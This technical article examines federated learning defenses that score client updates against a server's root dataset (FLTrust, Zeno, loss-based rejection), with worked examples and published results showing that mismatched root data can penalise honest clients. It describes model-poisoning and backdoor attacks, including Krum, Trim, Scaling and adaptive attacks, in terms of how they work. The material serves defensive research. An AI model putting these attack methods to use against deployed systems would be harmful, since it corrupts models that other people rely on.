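# Mismatch between server root data and client data in federated poisoning defenses

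## How a server scores clients against its own data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the people or organisations holding them. A central server coordinates many participants, called clients, which do the training. The clients may be millions of phones or a few dozen hospitals. Google uses the method for Gboard, its Android keyboard, and *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) also mentions a bank's credit-risk model and a drug-discovery project shared by more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

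Since the server never sees the clients' data, it has trouble telling an honest client from one trying to corrupt the model. One family of defenses gives the server a small clean dataset, called the root dataset (or the validation, proxy or seed dataset in some papers), and uses it to judge what each client sends. The judgement is less reliable when the root dataset doesn't closely resemble the clients' data, and an honest client can then look like an attacker.

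### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named and described federated learning, in which training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model, with parameters w, to all clients or a random subset. Client i trains the model a little further on its own data to get parameters wᵢ, then sends back the client update gᵢ = wᵢ − w. The server combines the client updates into a single update g, moves the model to w + αg, where α is a step size, and starts the next round. In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), g is the average of the client updates, weighted by how many examples each client holds.

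*Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017), the post in which Google presented the method to the public, describes how Gboard records on the phone whether a user clicked a suggested query and trains on that record there. It also describes a cryptographic protocol that lets the server decrypt only the average of hundreds or thousands of updates. Defenses that score clients conflict with this protocol because the server has to see each update separately.

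### What a malicious client can do

A plain average of client updates offers no protection, because one client can send an update large enough to outweigh all the others and move the model wherever the attacker likes. Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts a client's training examples and then trains normally, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the update itself. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted or backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on chosen inputs and leaves it accurate elsewhere.

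Before root datasets, the usual defense was to compare clients with one another. The Krum rule keeps only the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. Trimmed mean takes each parameter in turn, throws away the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, while the median rule takes the middle value. Several of the attacks that recur in the experiments take their names from the rules they are meant to break:

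- Label flipping is meant to teach the model wrong answers: the malicious client relabels its examples (with ten digits, 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8) and trains on them.
- The Krum attack is meant to get a harmful update chosen by Krum, and the attacker does this by sending a tight cluster of near-identical updates that vouch for one another.
- The Trim attack is meant to shift the trimmed mean or the median, with parameter values at or just past the honest extremes on the harmful side.
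- The Scaling attack is meant to plant a backdoor: the client trains on examples carrying a trigger pattern and a false label, then multiplies its update by a large factor so that averaging does not dilute it.
- The adaptive attack is meant to defeat one particular defense, so the attacker puts that defense's own formula into an optimisation and searches for the updates that do most damage under it.

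*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Krum and Trim attacks. It also introduced the general method behind the adaptive attack, which is to find the malicious updates that push the model furthest against the direction it would have taken without an attack. In one experiment, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients training a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and saw only those 20 clients' data and models. Under the Krum rule, the attack raised the error rate from 0.11 to 0.75, while the error rate with label flipping was 0.10.

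### FLTrust: scoring by direction

Cao and colleagues blame such failures on the lack of any fixed point of trust: if every client may be malicious, comparing clients with each other cannot settle which of them to believe. Their remedy is to make the server train as though it were one more client. In each round it takes the current model, trains it on the root dataset with the same procedure and settings as the clients, and obtains its own change in parameters, the reference update g₀. It then scores every client update by how far its direction agrees with g₀:

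TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)), where cos(gᵢ, g₀) = (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖)

The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The server sets negative values to zero, and the result is the client's trust score. Next it rescales every client update to the length of the reference update:

ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ

Finally it takes the average, weighted by trust score, and applies it to the model:

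g = (TS₁ḡ₁ + … + TSₙḡₙ) / (TS₁ + … + TSₙ), then w ← w + αg

Suppose three clients have cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. Their weights are two thirds, one third and zero. Cosines of 0.06, 0.03 and −0.02 would give the same weights, because the formula divides by the total. A low positive cosine therefore reduces a client's influence only if other clients score higher. In each round, the server ignores any client whose cosine is zero or below. The rescaling also means that g can never be longer than g₀, so the root data limit how far the model moves in each round, as well as providing the direction against which clients are scored.

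The rescaling shrinks the oversized updates of a Scaling attack. It also enlarges small updates, on the reasoning that these more often come from honest clients.

Cao and colleagues tested the method's components by removing or changing them, using MNIST with clients whose digits differed and a root dataset of 100 images. The full method had an error rate of 0.05 without an attack and at most 0.06 under any attack. Without the rescaling, the Scaling attack raised the error rate to 0.94. Adding the reference update to the average with a score of 1 let the adaptive attack raise it to 0.94 as well. Training on the 100 root images alone gave an error rate of 0.21, so the root data were far too limited to train a good model on their own but sufficient to guide training with the clients' updates.

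Leaving negative cosines in place raised the error to 0.28 even without an attack. Setting negative values to zero has an effect only if some values are negative, so some honest clients in that run must have produced updates that pointed away from the reference update.

FLTrust also has a proven bound on how far the learnt model can be from the best possible one, whatever the number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the root data and every client's data are independent samples from the same distribution. Where that assumption fails, the evidence for FLTrust is experimental. Cao and colleagues found that it withstood a moderate bias in the root data towards one class.

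### Scoring by loss

A server can also skip the comparison of directions and simply try each update out. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and a loss score records how much an update lowers or raises the loss on the root data. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, use this formula:

Score(u) = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here x is the current parameters and f is the average loss on a few examples that the server draws. Zeno's clients send gradients, which point towards higher loss, so the server applies an update u by subtracting γu from x, where γ is the learning rate. The first two terms are the loss before the update minus the loss after it. The last term penalizes the update's length with weight ρ, because a small faulty update does less harm and is easier for correct updates to cancel. The server drops the b lowest-scoring of the m clients and averages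 the remaining updates with equal weight. It draws new examples each round after the updates arrive, so that a faulty client cannot fit its update to them.

Zeno's test needs very little data. Xie and colleagues scored updates on four images at a time from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When 12 of the 20 clients sent gradients with the sign reversed, Zeno was the only rule they compared that kept the model from diverging. But the theory behind it assumes that the loss on the server's examples, on average, equals the loss over the whole problem. When Xie and colleagues consider clients with differing data, the server holds the entire dataset and hands out portions of it. This is a reasonable model of volunteer computing, but not of federated learning, where the central difficulty is that the server does not have the data.

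Fang and colleagues proposed a different test alongside their attacks. Zeno applies each update to the current model by itself, whereas in this test the server computes the new global model once with the client included and once without it, then compares the two on the root data. Loss-based rejection compares their losses, and error-based rejection compares their error rates. The server then discards the c clients whose inclusion does the most harm, where c is the assumed maximum number of attackers, and merges the rest with Krum, trimmed mean or the median. Unlike Zeno, the test does not penalize long updates.

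The results were mixed. With 100 root images taken at random from the MNIST test set, loss-based rejection cut the error of trimmed mean under the Trim attack from 0.23 to 0.12, the same as with no attack. Against the Krum attack on Krum, it cut the error only from 0.72 to 0.58. This is likely because the malicious updates are nearly identical, so if one is removed, Krum can pick another, and no single malicious client appears to matter much. The defense sometimes increased the error. Under the Trim attack, the median rule's error rose from 0.19 to 0.25 when error-based rejection was added, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest clients. They also warn that the model may be slower to learn from new data, because updates based on such data can look malicious. Since the server always discards c clients, it discards honest ones whenever there are fewer than c attackers.

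### Where the root data come from

Federated learning exists to avoid copying clients' data to the server, so the server can't get a good match by taking a random sample of that data. In McMahan and colleagues' definition, a client's data never go to the server, and they point out that what people type on a phone includes passwords and private messages. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes the same arrangement at Google, where raw typing stays on each user's device. Sampling is also a security risk because the server would collect some examples from malicious clients, and Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if the root data are poisoned.

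So the server has to find substitutes. Public data are easy to get, but McMahan and colleagues expected them to differ substantially from the data on people's phones, because chat messages are written differently from Wikipedia articles and everyday snapshots look different from typical Flickr photos. Cao and colleagues suggest collecting the data by hand, which is affordable for a hundred or so examples. For instance, a company could pay workers to label digits. They also report that Google had its employees type with Gboard to create the root dataset for next-word prediction. Employees are convenient and can be trusted not to poison the data, but there is little reason to think they write like Android users in general.

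Most experiments test an easier case, in which the root data closely matches the client data. By default, Cao and colleagues drew the root data at random from the pooled training examples and then removed those examples from the clients. A real server could not do that, so these results show how the method performs when the match is close to ideal.

### How clients differ, and how root data can miss them

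Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is a separate draw from the same source. Client data are rarely IID, since each phone's data, for example, reflect one person's habits. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives client i its own distribution Pᵢ(x, y) over inputs x and labels y, and calls the data non-IID when these distributions differ between clients.

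Researchers usually create such differences artificially, by dividing an ordinary dataset unevenly. In the FLTrust experiments, a parameter q sets the client skew. Cao and colleagues split the clients into as many groups as there are classes and tie each class to one group. A training example goes to the group tied to its label with probability q, and otherwise to a random other group. With 100 clients, ten digits and q = 0.5, an image of a 5 goes to the fives group half the time and to any other given group about 5.6% of the time, so roughly half of the data held by a client in the fives group is fives. With ten classes, q = 0.1 produces no skew, because each example is equally likely to go to any group.

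The other common control is the Dirichlet parameter, often written α (unrelated to the step size above). For each client, the experimenter draws a set of class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into parts. When α is very large, all clients have the same mix of classes, and as it approaches zero, each client holds a single class, so a smaller α means a more uneven split, the reverse of q. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) explored the full range and found that skew lowers accuracy even without an attacker. In its most uneven settings, plain federated averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The method remains common, and *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats an α of 0.5 as severe.

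Both controls describe how clients differ from each other. Mismatch is the difference between the root data and the clients' data, and it comes in three kinds.

Class mismatch means that the root data and the clients' data have different class shares. For example, if the server's animal photographs come from Europe, few will show kangaroos, which are common in photographs on Australian phones.

With feature mismatch, the server and client data have the same classes, but the examples within each class look different. For example, a server's photographs of parked cars in a warm city contain no snow, while most of a client's photographs from a northern winter may show it.

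Size mismatch means the server has too little root data to represent the clients. Even a fairly chosen set of a hundred typed sentences cannot cover the slang, names and spelling habits of millions of people.

The matching terms for differences among clients are label skew, feature skew and quantity skew. Quantity skew means only that some clients hold more data than others, so it is not the same as size mismatch. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that feature skew is much harder to quantify than label skew, which simple statistics can capture. Real datasets probably mix all of these effects, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, but partly because of this difficulty, most artificial ones vary only the class shares, as both q and the Dirichlet parameter do.

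## Why honest clients with unusual data score low

A trust score measures how closely a client update agrees with the reference update. Tampering can lower the score, but so can honest data that differ from the root data. In an example small enough to calculate by hand, an honest client scores far below an attacker.

### Three clients and three classes

Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and every input is one-hot, meaning a list of three numbers with a 1 in the position of its class and 0 elsewhere. The model is a table of weights with one column for each input position. For an A input, the model uses the three weights in column A, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. All weights start at zero, so the model initially gives each class a probability of 1/3 for every input.

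A gradient step on one example takes the correct answer, subtracts the model's prediction, and adds the result to the column that the example uses. For a correctly labelled A example, the result is (1, 0, 0) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which goes into column A. B and C examples add vectors of the same length to their own columns. A client's update is the average over its examples, so each column grows in proportion to the client's share of that class. If the client's class shares are s and the root dataset's are r, the cosine between two correctly labelled updates is then just the cosine between their class shares:

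cos(gᵢ, g₀) = (s · r) / (‖s‖ ‖r‖)

Suppose the root data are half A and half B, with no C, so r = (0.5, 0.5, 0). Three clients take part. A typical honest client has shares (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and an honest C specialist has (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The attacker has the same data as the typical client but labels its C examples as A.

| Client | Shares of A, B, C | Trust score | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
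| Typical honest client | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.988 | 46% |
| Honest C specialist | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Attacker (C relabelled as A) | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.988 | 46% |

The specialist's score is 0.1 / (0.707 × 0.812) = 0.174. Its C examples make its update longer but don't change its dot product with g₀, because column C of g₀ is zero. The attacker's false labels also affect only column C, so they don't lower its score, which is the same as that of the honest client whose data it shares. Feature mismatch can have the same effect. If snowy photographs activate inputs that no root photograph activates, the part of a client's update for those inputs lowers its cosine even if the labels are correct.

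With equal weights, each client would contribute 33% of the average. The trust scores cut the specialist's share to 8%. This affects class C most, because the specialist holds most of the C examples. After FLTrust rescales the updates to a common length, the strength of each client's signal on class C is its share of C divided by ‖s‖. The correct signal is 0.155 from the typical client and 0.985 from the specialist, while the wrong signal from the attacker is 0.155. The ratio of correct to wrong signal is about 7.3 to 1 with equal weights, but weighting by trust score reduces it to about 2.1 to 1.

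The model still learns to classify C inputs correctly, but by a much smaller margin. Three such attackers would be enough to make it label C inputs as A after the first round, compared with eight under equal weights.

### When classes share features

One-hot inputs are the mildest case, because what a model learns about C doesn't affect its predictions for A and B. Real classes have features in common. At the other extreme, suppose every input is the number 1, so the model can learn only how common each class is. A client's update is then its class shares minus (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

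The reference update becomes (1/6, 1/6, −1/3). A client with only C examples sends (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), which is −2 times the reference update, so its cosine is −1 and FLTrust removes the client's update. The C specialist's cosine is also −1, although a fifth of its examples are A or B. The typical client's cosine is 1 and the attacker's is 0.985.

Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so training on root examples that never carry the label C lowers the probability the model assigns to C, while training on data from a client that specializes in C raises it. The two updates conflict even though every label in both datasets is correct.

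Most real models lie between these extremes. If each input has both its one-hot part and the shared feature, the specialist's update has a cosine of −0.27, so FLTrust still removes it. The attacker now scores 0.986, slightly more than the typical client's 0.984, because relabelling its C examples brings its class shares closer to those of the root data. This kind of conflict could explain the honest updates with negative cosines in the experiments of Cao and colleagues.

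### Loss scores give the same ranking

A loss score does not compare directions, so one might expect it to be fairer to the specialist. For small steps, however, the two methods use nearly the same quantity. If f is the loss on the root data and g₀ is one gradient step on those data, then applying client update gᵢ with a small step γ lowers the loss by

f(w) − f(w + γgᵢ) ≈ γ (gᵢ · g₀)

This is γ times the numerator of the cosine. In the one-hot example it is 0.30γ for both the typical client and the attacker, and 0.067γ for the specialist, the same ranking as before. The typical client and the attacker would tie even without the approximation, because their updates differ only in column C, which no root example uses, and so give exactly the same root loss at any step size.

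Zeno also subtracts a penalty for the squared length of the update, which lowers the specialist's score more than the others'. The specialist's update has a squared length of 0.44, against 0.28 for the other two, because its examples mostly affect the same column. A server that discards the lowest-scoring client would therefore discard the specialist and keep the attacker. With the shared feature as the only input, the specialist's update even raises the root loss.

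### Rescaling slows learning for everyone

FLTrust rescales every client update to the length of g₀, so a model that already fits the root data can take only short steps, even when it still has much to learn from the clients' data.

Suppose the one-hot model now gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on A and B inputs but has learnt nothing about C. The reference update has shrunk from 0.577 to 0.087 because the model's errors on the root examples are now small. The specialist's update is still 0.653 long, nearly all of it about C, and the server cuts it to 0.087. Its trust score has also dropped, from 0.174 to 0.027, because the small part of its update that agreed with the root data has almost vanished. Its weight is now just under 2%. Together, the lower weight and the shorter step make its contribution to class C about 28 times smaller than in the first round, even though the model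 is no better at C than it was then.

The typical client has to take the shorter step too. The server could compensate with a larger step size α, but this would enlarge every client's contribution equally and leave the specialist's weight at 2%.

The severity of the slowdown depends on how closely the root data match the clients' data. When Cao and colleagues trained on MNIST with a root dataset drawn at random from the clients' pooled data, FLTrust's training error fell as fast as that of federated averaging. A matched root dataset contains examples of every common class, so the reference update stays large until the model has learnt them all. The slowdown should be worst where the root data are easy to fit and lack something in the clients' data.

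Rescaling also removes the advantage an atypical client might otherwise get from having more data. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) points out that in FLTrust, a client's influence depends only on the direction of its update, not on its number of examples. A hospital with 50,000 scans of a rare condition therefore has no more influence than a clinic with 50 if their updates point the same way, whereas federated averaging would weight the hospital a thousand times more heavily.

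### What the proofs assume

The proven bound for FLTrust, Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, covers none of these cases, because it assumes that the root data and all the client data come from one distribution. After t rounds, it puts the distance between the model wᵗ and the best model w* at no more than

(1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ, where Δ₁ = σ₁ √(2/|D₀|) √(d log 6 + log(3/δ))

Here |D₀| is the number of root examples, d is the number of model parameters, σ₁ reflects how much gradients vary between examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The error term Δ₁ shrinks as one over the square root of |D₀|, so quadrupling the number of root examples halves it. Δ₁ is large in practice, about 60 times σ₁ with 100 root examples and a network of 100,000 parameters. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point, and neural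 network losses are not strongly convex.

A more basic problem is that the bound grows with every round instead of settling. Its first term shrinks over the rounds only if 1 − ρ is less than 1. The theorem defines 1 − ρ as √(1 − μ²/4L²) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL, where μ and L are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss and Δ₂ is another positive sampling term. The proof sets α = μ/(2L²), which makes the last term equal to μ/L. That is always more than the amount by which the square root falls short of 1, so 1 − ρ is greater than 1.

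Lemma 1, a step in the same proof, is more useful here because it doesn't need the clients and the server to have matching data. Write G for the ideal update, the gradient step that would lower the loss over all the clients' data. In every round, whatever the number of malicious clients,

‖g − G‖ ≤ 3‖g₀ − G‖ + 2‖G‖

The combined update g is never longer than g₀, so the two are at most 2‖g₀‖ apart. The distance from g to G is therefore at most 2‖g₀‖ + ‖g₀ − G‖. Since ‖g₀‖ is at most ‖g₀ − G‖ + ‖G‖, that distance is at most 3‖g₀ − G‖ + 2‖G‖.

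Mismatch enters through g₀ − G. Let G₀ be the update that the server would compute if it had unlimited data from the same source as its root dataset. Then

‖g₀ − G‖ ≤ ‖g₀ − G₀‖ + ‖G₀ − G‖

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as the server collects more root data. The second part is the difference between how the root source and the clients' data would change the model, and more root data does not reduce it. At the clients' best model, G is zero, so even with unlimited root data the lemma allows an error of up to 3‖G₀ − G‖ in each round.

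FLTrust's formula shows that such an error actually occurs, whereas an upper bound shows only that it is possible. Every update with a positive score has a positive cosine with g₀, so the weighted average of these updates also points partly along g₀. If the root data give a nonzero g₀ at the clients' best model, and at least one client has a positive score there, the global model moves away from that point even when every client is honest.

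Suppose the shared-feature example has only the two honest clients, with equal amounts of data. Their combined class shares are (0.275, 0.275, 0.45), and the best model predicts those probabilities. At that point the two client updates are equal and opposite, so a plain average would leave the model unchanged. The reference update is (0.225, 0.225, −0.45), with length 0.55. FLTrust gives the typical client a score of 1 and the specialist a score of 0, scales the typical client's update to length 0.55, and moves the model away from C. With small steps, the model keeps moving until it gives C a probability of about 10%, which is the typical client's share, instead of the correct 45%. Adding any number of root examples of A and B would not change this. The version of FLTrust in *Federated Art Chase* would push C even further, towards 0%, because it applies g₀ by itself whenever all the scores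 are zero.

The lasting error comes from the difference in gradients, which can disappear even when class shares differ. In the one-hot version, the model can fit all three classes at once, so every gradient approaches zero, and class mismatch slows learning without changing the best model. A large network that can fit all the clients' data may be closer to this case, while a small model, or one that has to weigh ambiguous inputs, is closer to the case with lasting error.

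The equivalent assumption for loss scores is easier to see in Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*. Their server measures each client's model on its own trusted data, sorts the losses into a low group and a high group with a standard clustering method, and averages the models in the low group. The assumption is that the average loss on the server's data, f_S, never differs from the true loss f by more than δ, whatever the model's parameters. (This δ is unrelated to the probability in FLTrust's theorem.) If the server keeps only the model with the lowest f_S, then:

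true loss of the chosen model ≤ average true loss of the honest models + 2δ

The attackers do not appear in the bound because a malicious model can be chosen only if its loss on the server's data is no higher than that of any honest model. One δ accounts for judging the chosen model on the server's data, and the other for judging the honest models on it. Kritharakis and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, δ shrinks in proportion to the number of trusted examples, which they draw from the same distribution as the clients' data.

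Class mismatch breaks this assumption more completely than it breaks Lemma 1. Suppose that 45% of the clients' examples belong to class C, the server has no examples of C, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on A and B but 0.01 on C. The model's loss is 0.11 on the server's data and 2.13 on the clients'. An attacker can push the probability on C arbitrarily close to zero without changing f_S, so no finite δ holds for all models.

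Kritharakis and colleagues test their method on ten clients with IID data and leave data that differs between clients to future work. Their method normally splits the clients into two groups, so it can exclude honest clients even when nobody attacks. With IID data this barely lowers accuracy (67.0% on CIFAR-10, against 67.3% for a plain average), because the remaining clients hold the same kind of data. Accuracy would drop more if an excluded client were the only one with a particular class.

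### How often defenses reject honest clients

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how FLTrust and other defenses classified clients in runs without attackers, where every flagged client is honest. Averaged over all training rounds, FLTrust flagged 11% of clients on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which the clients differ naturally. On four other image datasets, split among clients with a skew q of 0.5, it flagged 17% on Tiny-ImageNet, 18% on CIFAR-10, 23% on MNIST and 25% on STL-10.

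In that comparison, FLAME, which clusters client updates and uses no root data, did worse than scoring against root data, flagging between 35% and 44% of honest clients. DeepSight, another defense, flagged no more than 8%. A high rejection rate does not necessarily reduce the model's accuracy. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, FLTrust still produced an accurate model on MNIST with the same skew. When many clients hold each digit, the model can still learn that digit if some of them are rejected in a given round.

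The server rejects more honest updates as clients' data diverge. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, trained a digit classifier with 50 clients, a fifth of which flipped their labels. The server applied each update to the current model, measured the change in accuracy on 1,000 held-out MNIST images, and rejected a client if its result was far below the median for that round. It also rejected updates that were too large or pointed too far from the clients' median update. Lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes clients' data differ more, reduced the share of honest updates the server accepted from 90.3% to 76.9% and raised the share of malicious updates it accepted from 4.2% to 11.5%.

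These rejections happened even though the server's images came from the same MNIST training set as the clients' data. A root dataset can match the clients' combined data and still differ sharply from any one client's. Shrestha and Joshi also designed the screen to be lenient by not requiring every update to improve accuracy on the server's images, because a useful update from skewed data can lower it temporarily. In the more skewed setting, final accuracy was 95.3% with the screen and 96.4% when the server used trust scores only as weights and rejected nobody.

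None of these figures shows whether the rejected clients were the unusual ones. That would require recording each honest client's score alongside a measure of how far its data lie from the root data, and such measurements are rare. Dou and colleagues report averages over all honest clients, which do not distinguish a defense that occasionally drops everyone from one that drops the same few clients in every round. Shrestha and Joshi say that their totals do not establish which honest clients were rejected, or whether those with highly skewed labels or little data fared worst. The three-class example gives a strong reason to expect that unusual clients are rejected more often, but there is little direct evidence of it.

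*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defenses against backdoor attacks while varying the label skew for all clients at once. One of them, FLShield, scores models by their loss on other clients' data instead of root data. As the skew increased, honest clients' scores fell towards those of the attackers, because a model trained on a few classes has a high loss on all the others. FLTrust typically caught only 45% to 55% of malicious clients when data were non-IID. The paper attributes FLTrust's errors with honest clients to large differences between those clients' data and the server's.

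Another test covered a limiting case in which each honest client held examples of a single class, while the attackers gave a false label to unusual images. Honest clients and attackers therefore each assigned one label to all their data. Only one of the nine defenses succeeded. It worked because the attackers' updates were suspiciously alike, which an attacker could avoid by adding random noise.

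Defenses that compare clients with one another instead of with root data also penalize unusual clients. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots the gradients of 100 honest non-IID clients training a model on CIFAR-10. Many of the gradients form a dense group to one side of the average of all honest gradients. Defenses that trust the densest group therefore give less weight to honest clients outside it, or remove them.

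An attacker can exploit this by placing gradients inside the dense group. On FEMNIST, this attack cut accuracy to 17.6% under the DnC defense, which had kept it at 75.4% or higher under each of the six earlier attacks in the comparison. Liu and colleagues attacked defenses that have no server data, and they did not count how many honest clients those defenses rejected. Their results still suggest a difficulty in choosing root data, because a root dataset modelled on the most common kind of client could produce a reference update close to the dense group and therefore some distance from the average that the server is trying to estimate.

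## Root data biased towards one class: the FLTrust experiments

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust under class mismatch by increasing the share of one class in the root dataset until it contained nothing else, while leaving the clients' data unchanged. FLTrust tolerated a surprising amount of bias before failing abruptly, and it usually failed at a lower level of bias when some clients were malicious.

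### How the test works

Cao and colleagues create the root dataset in two ways. In Case I, their default, they draw it at random from the clients' pooled data. In Case II, they take a chosen fraction of it, called the bias probability, from class 1 and the rest evenly from the other classes. With ten classes, a bias probability of 0.1 means no bias. At 0.4, a root dataset of 100 examples has 40 from class 1 and six or seven from each of the others.

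The test used six datasets. Two are versions of MNIST, one with data spread evenly across clients (q = 0.1) and one with a skewed split (q = 0.5). Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CH-MNIST (images of colorectal cancer tissue in eight classes) also use q = 0.5. The sixth, HAR, consists of phone sensor readings from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking or sitting. Each person is a client, so the data needs no artificial split.

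The experiments use 100 clients for most datasets, 40 for CH-MNIST and 30 for HAR. A fifth of the clients are malicious, and the root dataset always has 100 examples. For the adaptive attack, the attackers know every honest client's update and the reference update. A real attacker would rarely know this much, so the results under attack are close to a worst case.

Each cell below gives FLTrust's error rate without an attack, followed by its error rate under the adaptive attack.

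| Dataset | No bias | Bias 0.4 | Bias 0.6 | Bias 0.8 | Bias 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, q = 0.1 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 |
| MNIST, q = 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
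| HAR | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

### Little damage at first, then collapse

The error rate rises only slightly up to a bias of 0.4. The largest increase is 0.07, for CIFAR-10 under the adaptive attack. For every other combination of dataset and attack, including the four attacks left out of the table, the increase is 0.04 or less. A company whose root dataset had six times as many examples of one class as of any other might not notice a problem, although on MNIST with evenly spread clients an increase of 0.04 doubles the error.

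At higher bias, the model tends to stop working. A model that always gives the same answer has an error rate of 0.90 on ten equally common classes. In MNIST, 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones, so a model that always answers 1 has an error rate of 0.89, while always answering any other digit gives 0.90 or 0.91. FLTrust's error rate under the Krum attack is 0.89 at several of the higher bias settings, which suggests that the model was classifying every image as a 1, the digit that dominated the root data.

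The rescaling step may explain why such a model would not recover. A model that always predicts 1 fits a root dataset of ones perfectly, so the reference update shrinks almost to zero. Rescaling then shrinks the client updates that would train the model to recognize the other nine digits.

Biased root data can make FLTrust fail even without an attacker. On CIFAR-10 with only honest clients, plain federated averaging has an error rate of 0.16, while FLTrust with a root data bias of 0.8 has an error rate of 0.90.

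### Attackers make the defense fail sooner

On all six datasets, FLTrust collapses at a lower bias under the adaptive attack than with no attack. On Fashion-MNIST and CH-MNIST, the threshold drops from 1.0 to 0.6. Other attacks lower the threshold less consistently. On HAR and CH-MNIST, only the adaptive attack makes FLTrust collapse before the bias reaches 1.0, and the Scaling attack doesn't lower the threshold on any dataset.

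The one-hot model, in which an honest client's score depends only on class shares, helps to explain why attackers benefit from biased root data. With ten classes and evenly spread clients, every honest client scores 1 when the root data are unbiased, 0.71 at a bias of 0.4, 0.51 at 0.6 and 0.39 at 0.8. Honest clients' scores fall equally, so their weights relative to one another do not change. But attackers can choose the direction of their updates, and if 20 attackers out of 100 clients send updates that score 1, their combined weight rises from 20% with unbiased root data to 33% at a bias of 0.6 and 39% at 0.8. Copying the reference direction also becomes harmful in itself, because that direction now leads towards class 1.

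The Scaling attack's backdoor success rate, meaning the fraction of trigger-carrying test examples that get the attacker's chosen label, is at most 0.06 on every dataset and at every bias level, except on HAR at a bias of 1.0, where it is 0.34. Up to 0.8, the low rates mostly reflect real protection, since the model under this attack still works on every dataset but CIFAR-10. At 1.0, a low rate is little evidence of protection. The backdoor label on MNIST, for example, is 0, and a model that labels every input 1 never outputs 0.

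The exception on HAR may also have a simple explanation. The attacker's target label there is "walking upstairs", which is second in the list of activities. If the classes are numbered from zero, as they are in the label flipping attack, this is class 1, the same class that fills the root dataset. A model that predicts that class too often would appear to have a backdoor even if the trigger had no effect.

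### An unexplained result with the Krum attack

Without an attack, a biased root dataset does more harm when the clients' data is skewed, as would be expected if FLTrust down-weights honest clients for having unusual data. On MNIST, the error at a bias of 0.8 is 0.05 with evenly spread clients and 0.11 with skewed ones. At a bias of 1.0, the error rises to 0.34 with evenly spread clients and 0.80 with skewed ones. In the one-hot model with q = 0.5 and a bias of 0.6, clients in the ones group score 0.99 and all the others score 0.23, so the ones group receives 32% of the weight even though it makes up a tenth of the clients. At a bias of 0.8, it receives 41%.

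The pattern reverses under the Krum attack. At a bias of 0.6, the error is 0.89 with evenly spread clients and 0.12 with skewed ones. Cao and colleagues do not explain this, and the one-hot model predicts the opposite because skew lowers the honest clients' total score. In that model, 20 attackers who each scored 1 would hold 45% of the weight with skewed clients and 33% with evenly spread ones.

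One possible reason is that the attack pushes against the single client's update that Krum would otherwise have adopted. When clients have similar data, that update resembles the average, so the attack pushes in much the same direction every round, but when clients' data is skewed, the direction depends on which digits the chosen client holds, and pushes from different rounds may partly cancel.

The Fashion-MNIST result counts against this idea. That run uses the same client skew and network as the skewed MNIST run, yet the Krum attack raises its error to 0.90 at a bias of 0.6. The comparison is confounded, though, because the learning rate was twenty times higher for Fashion-MNIST.

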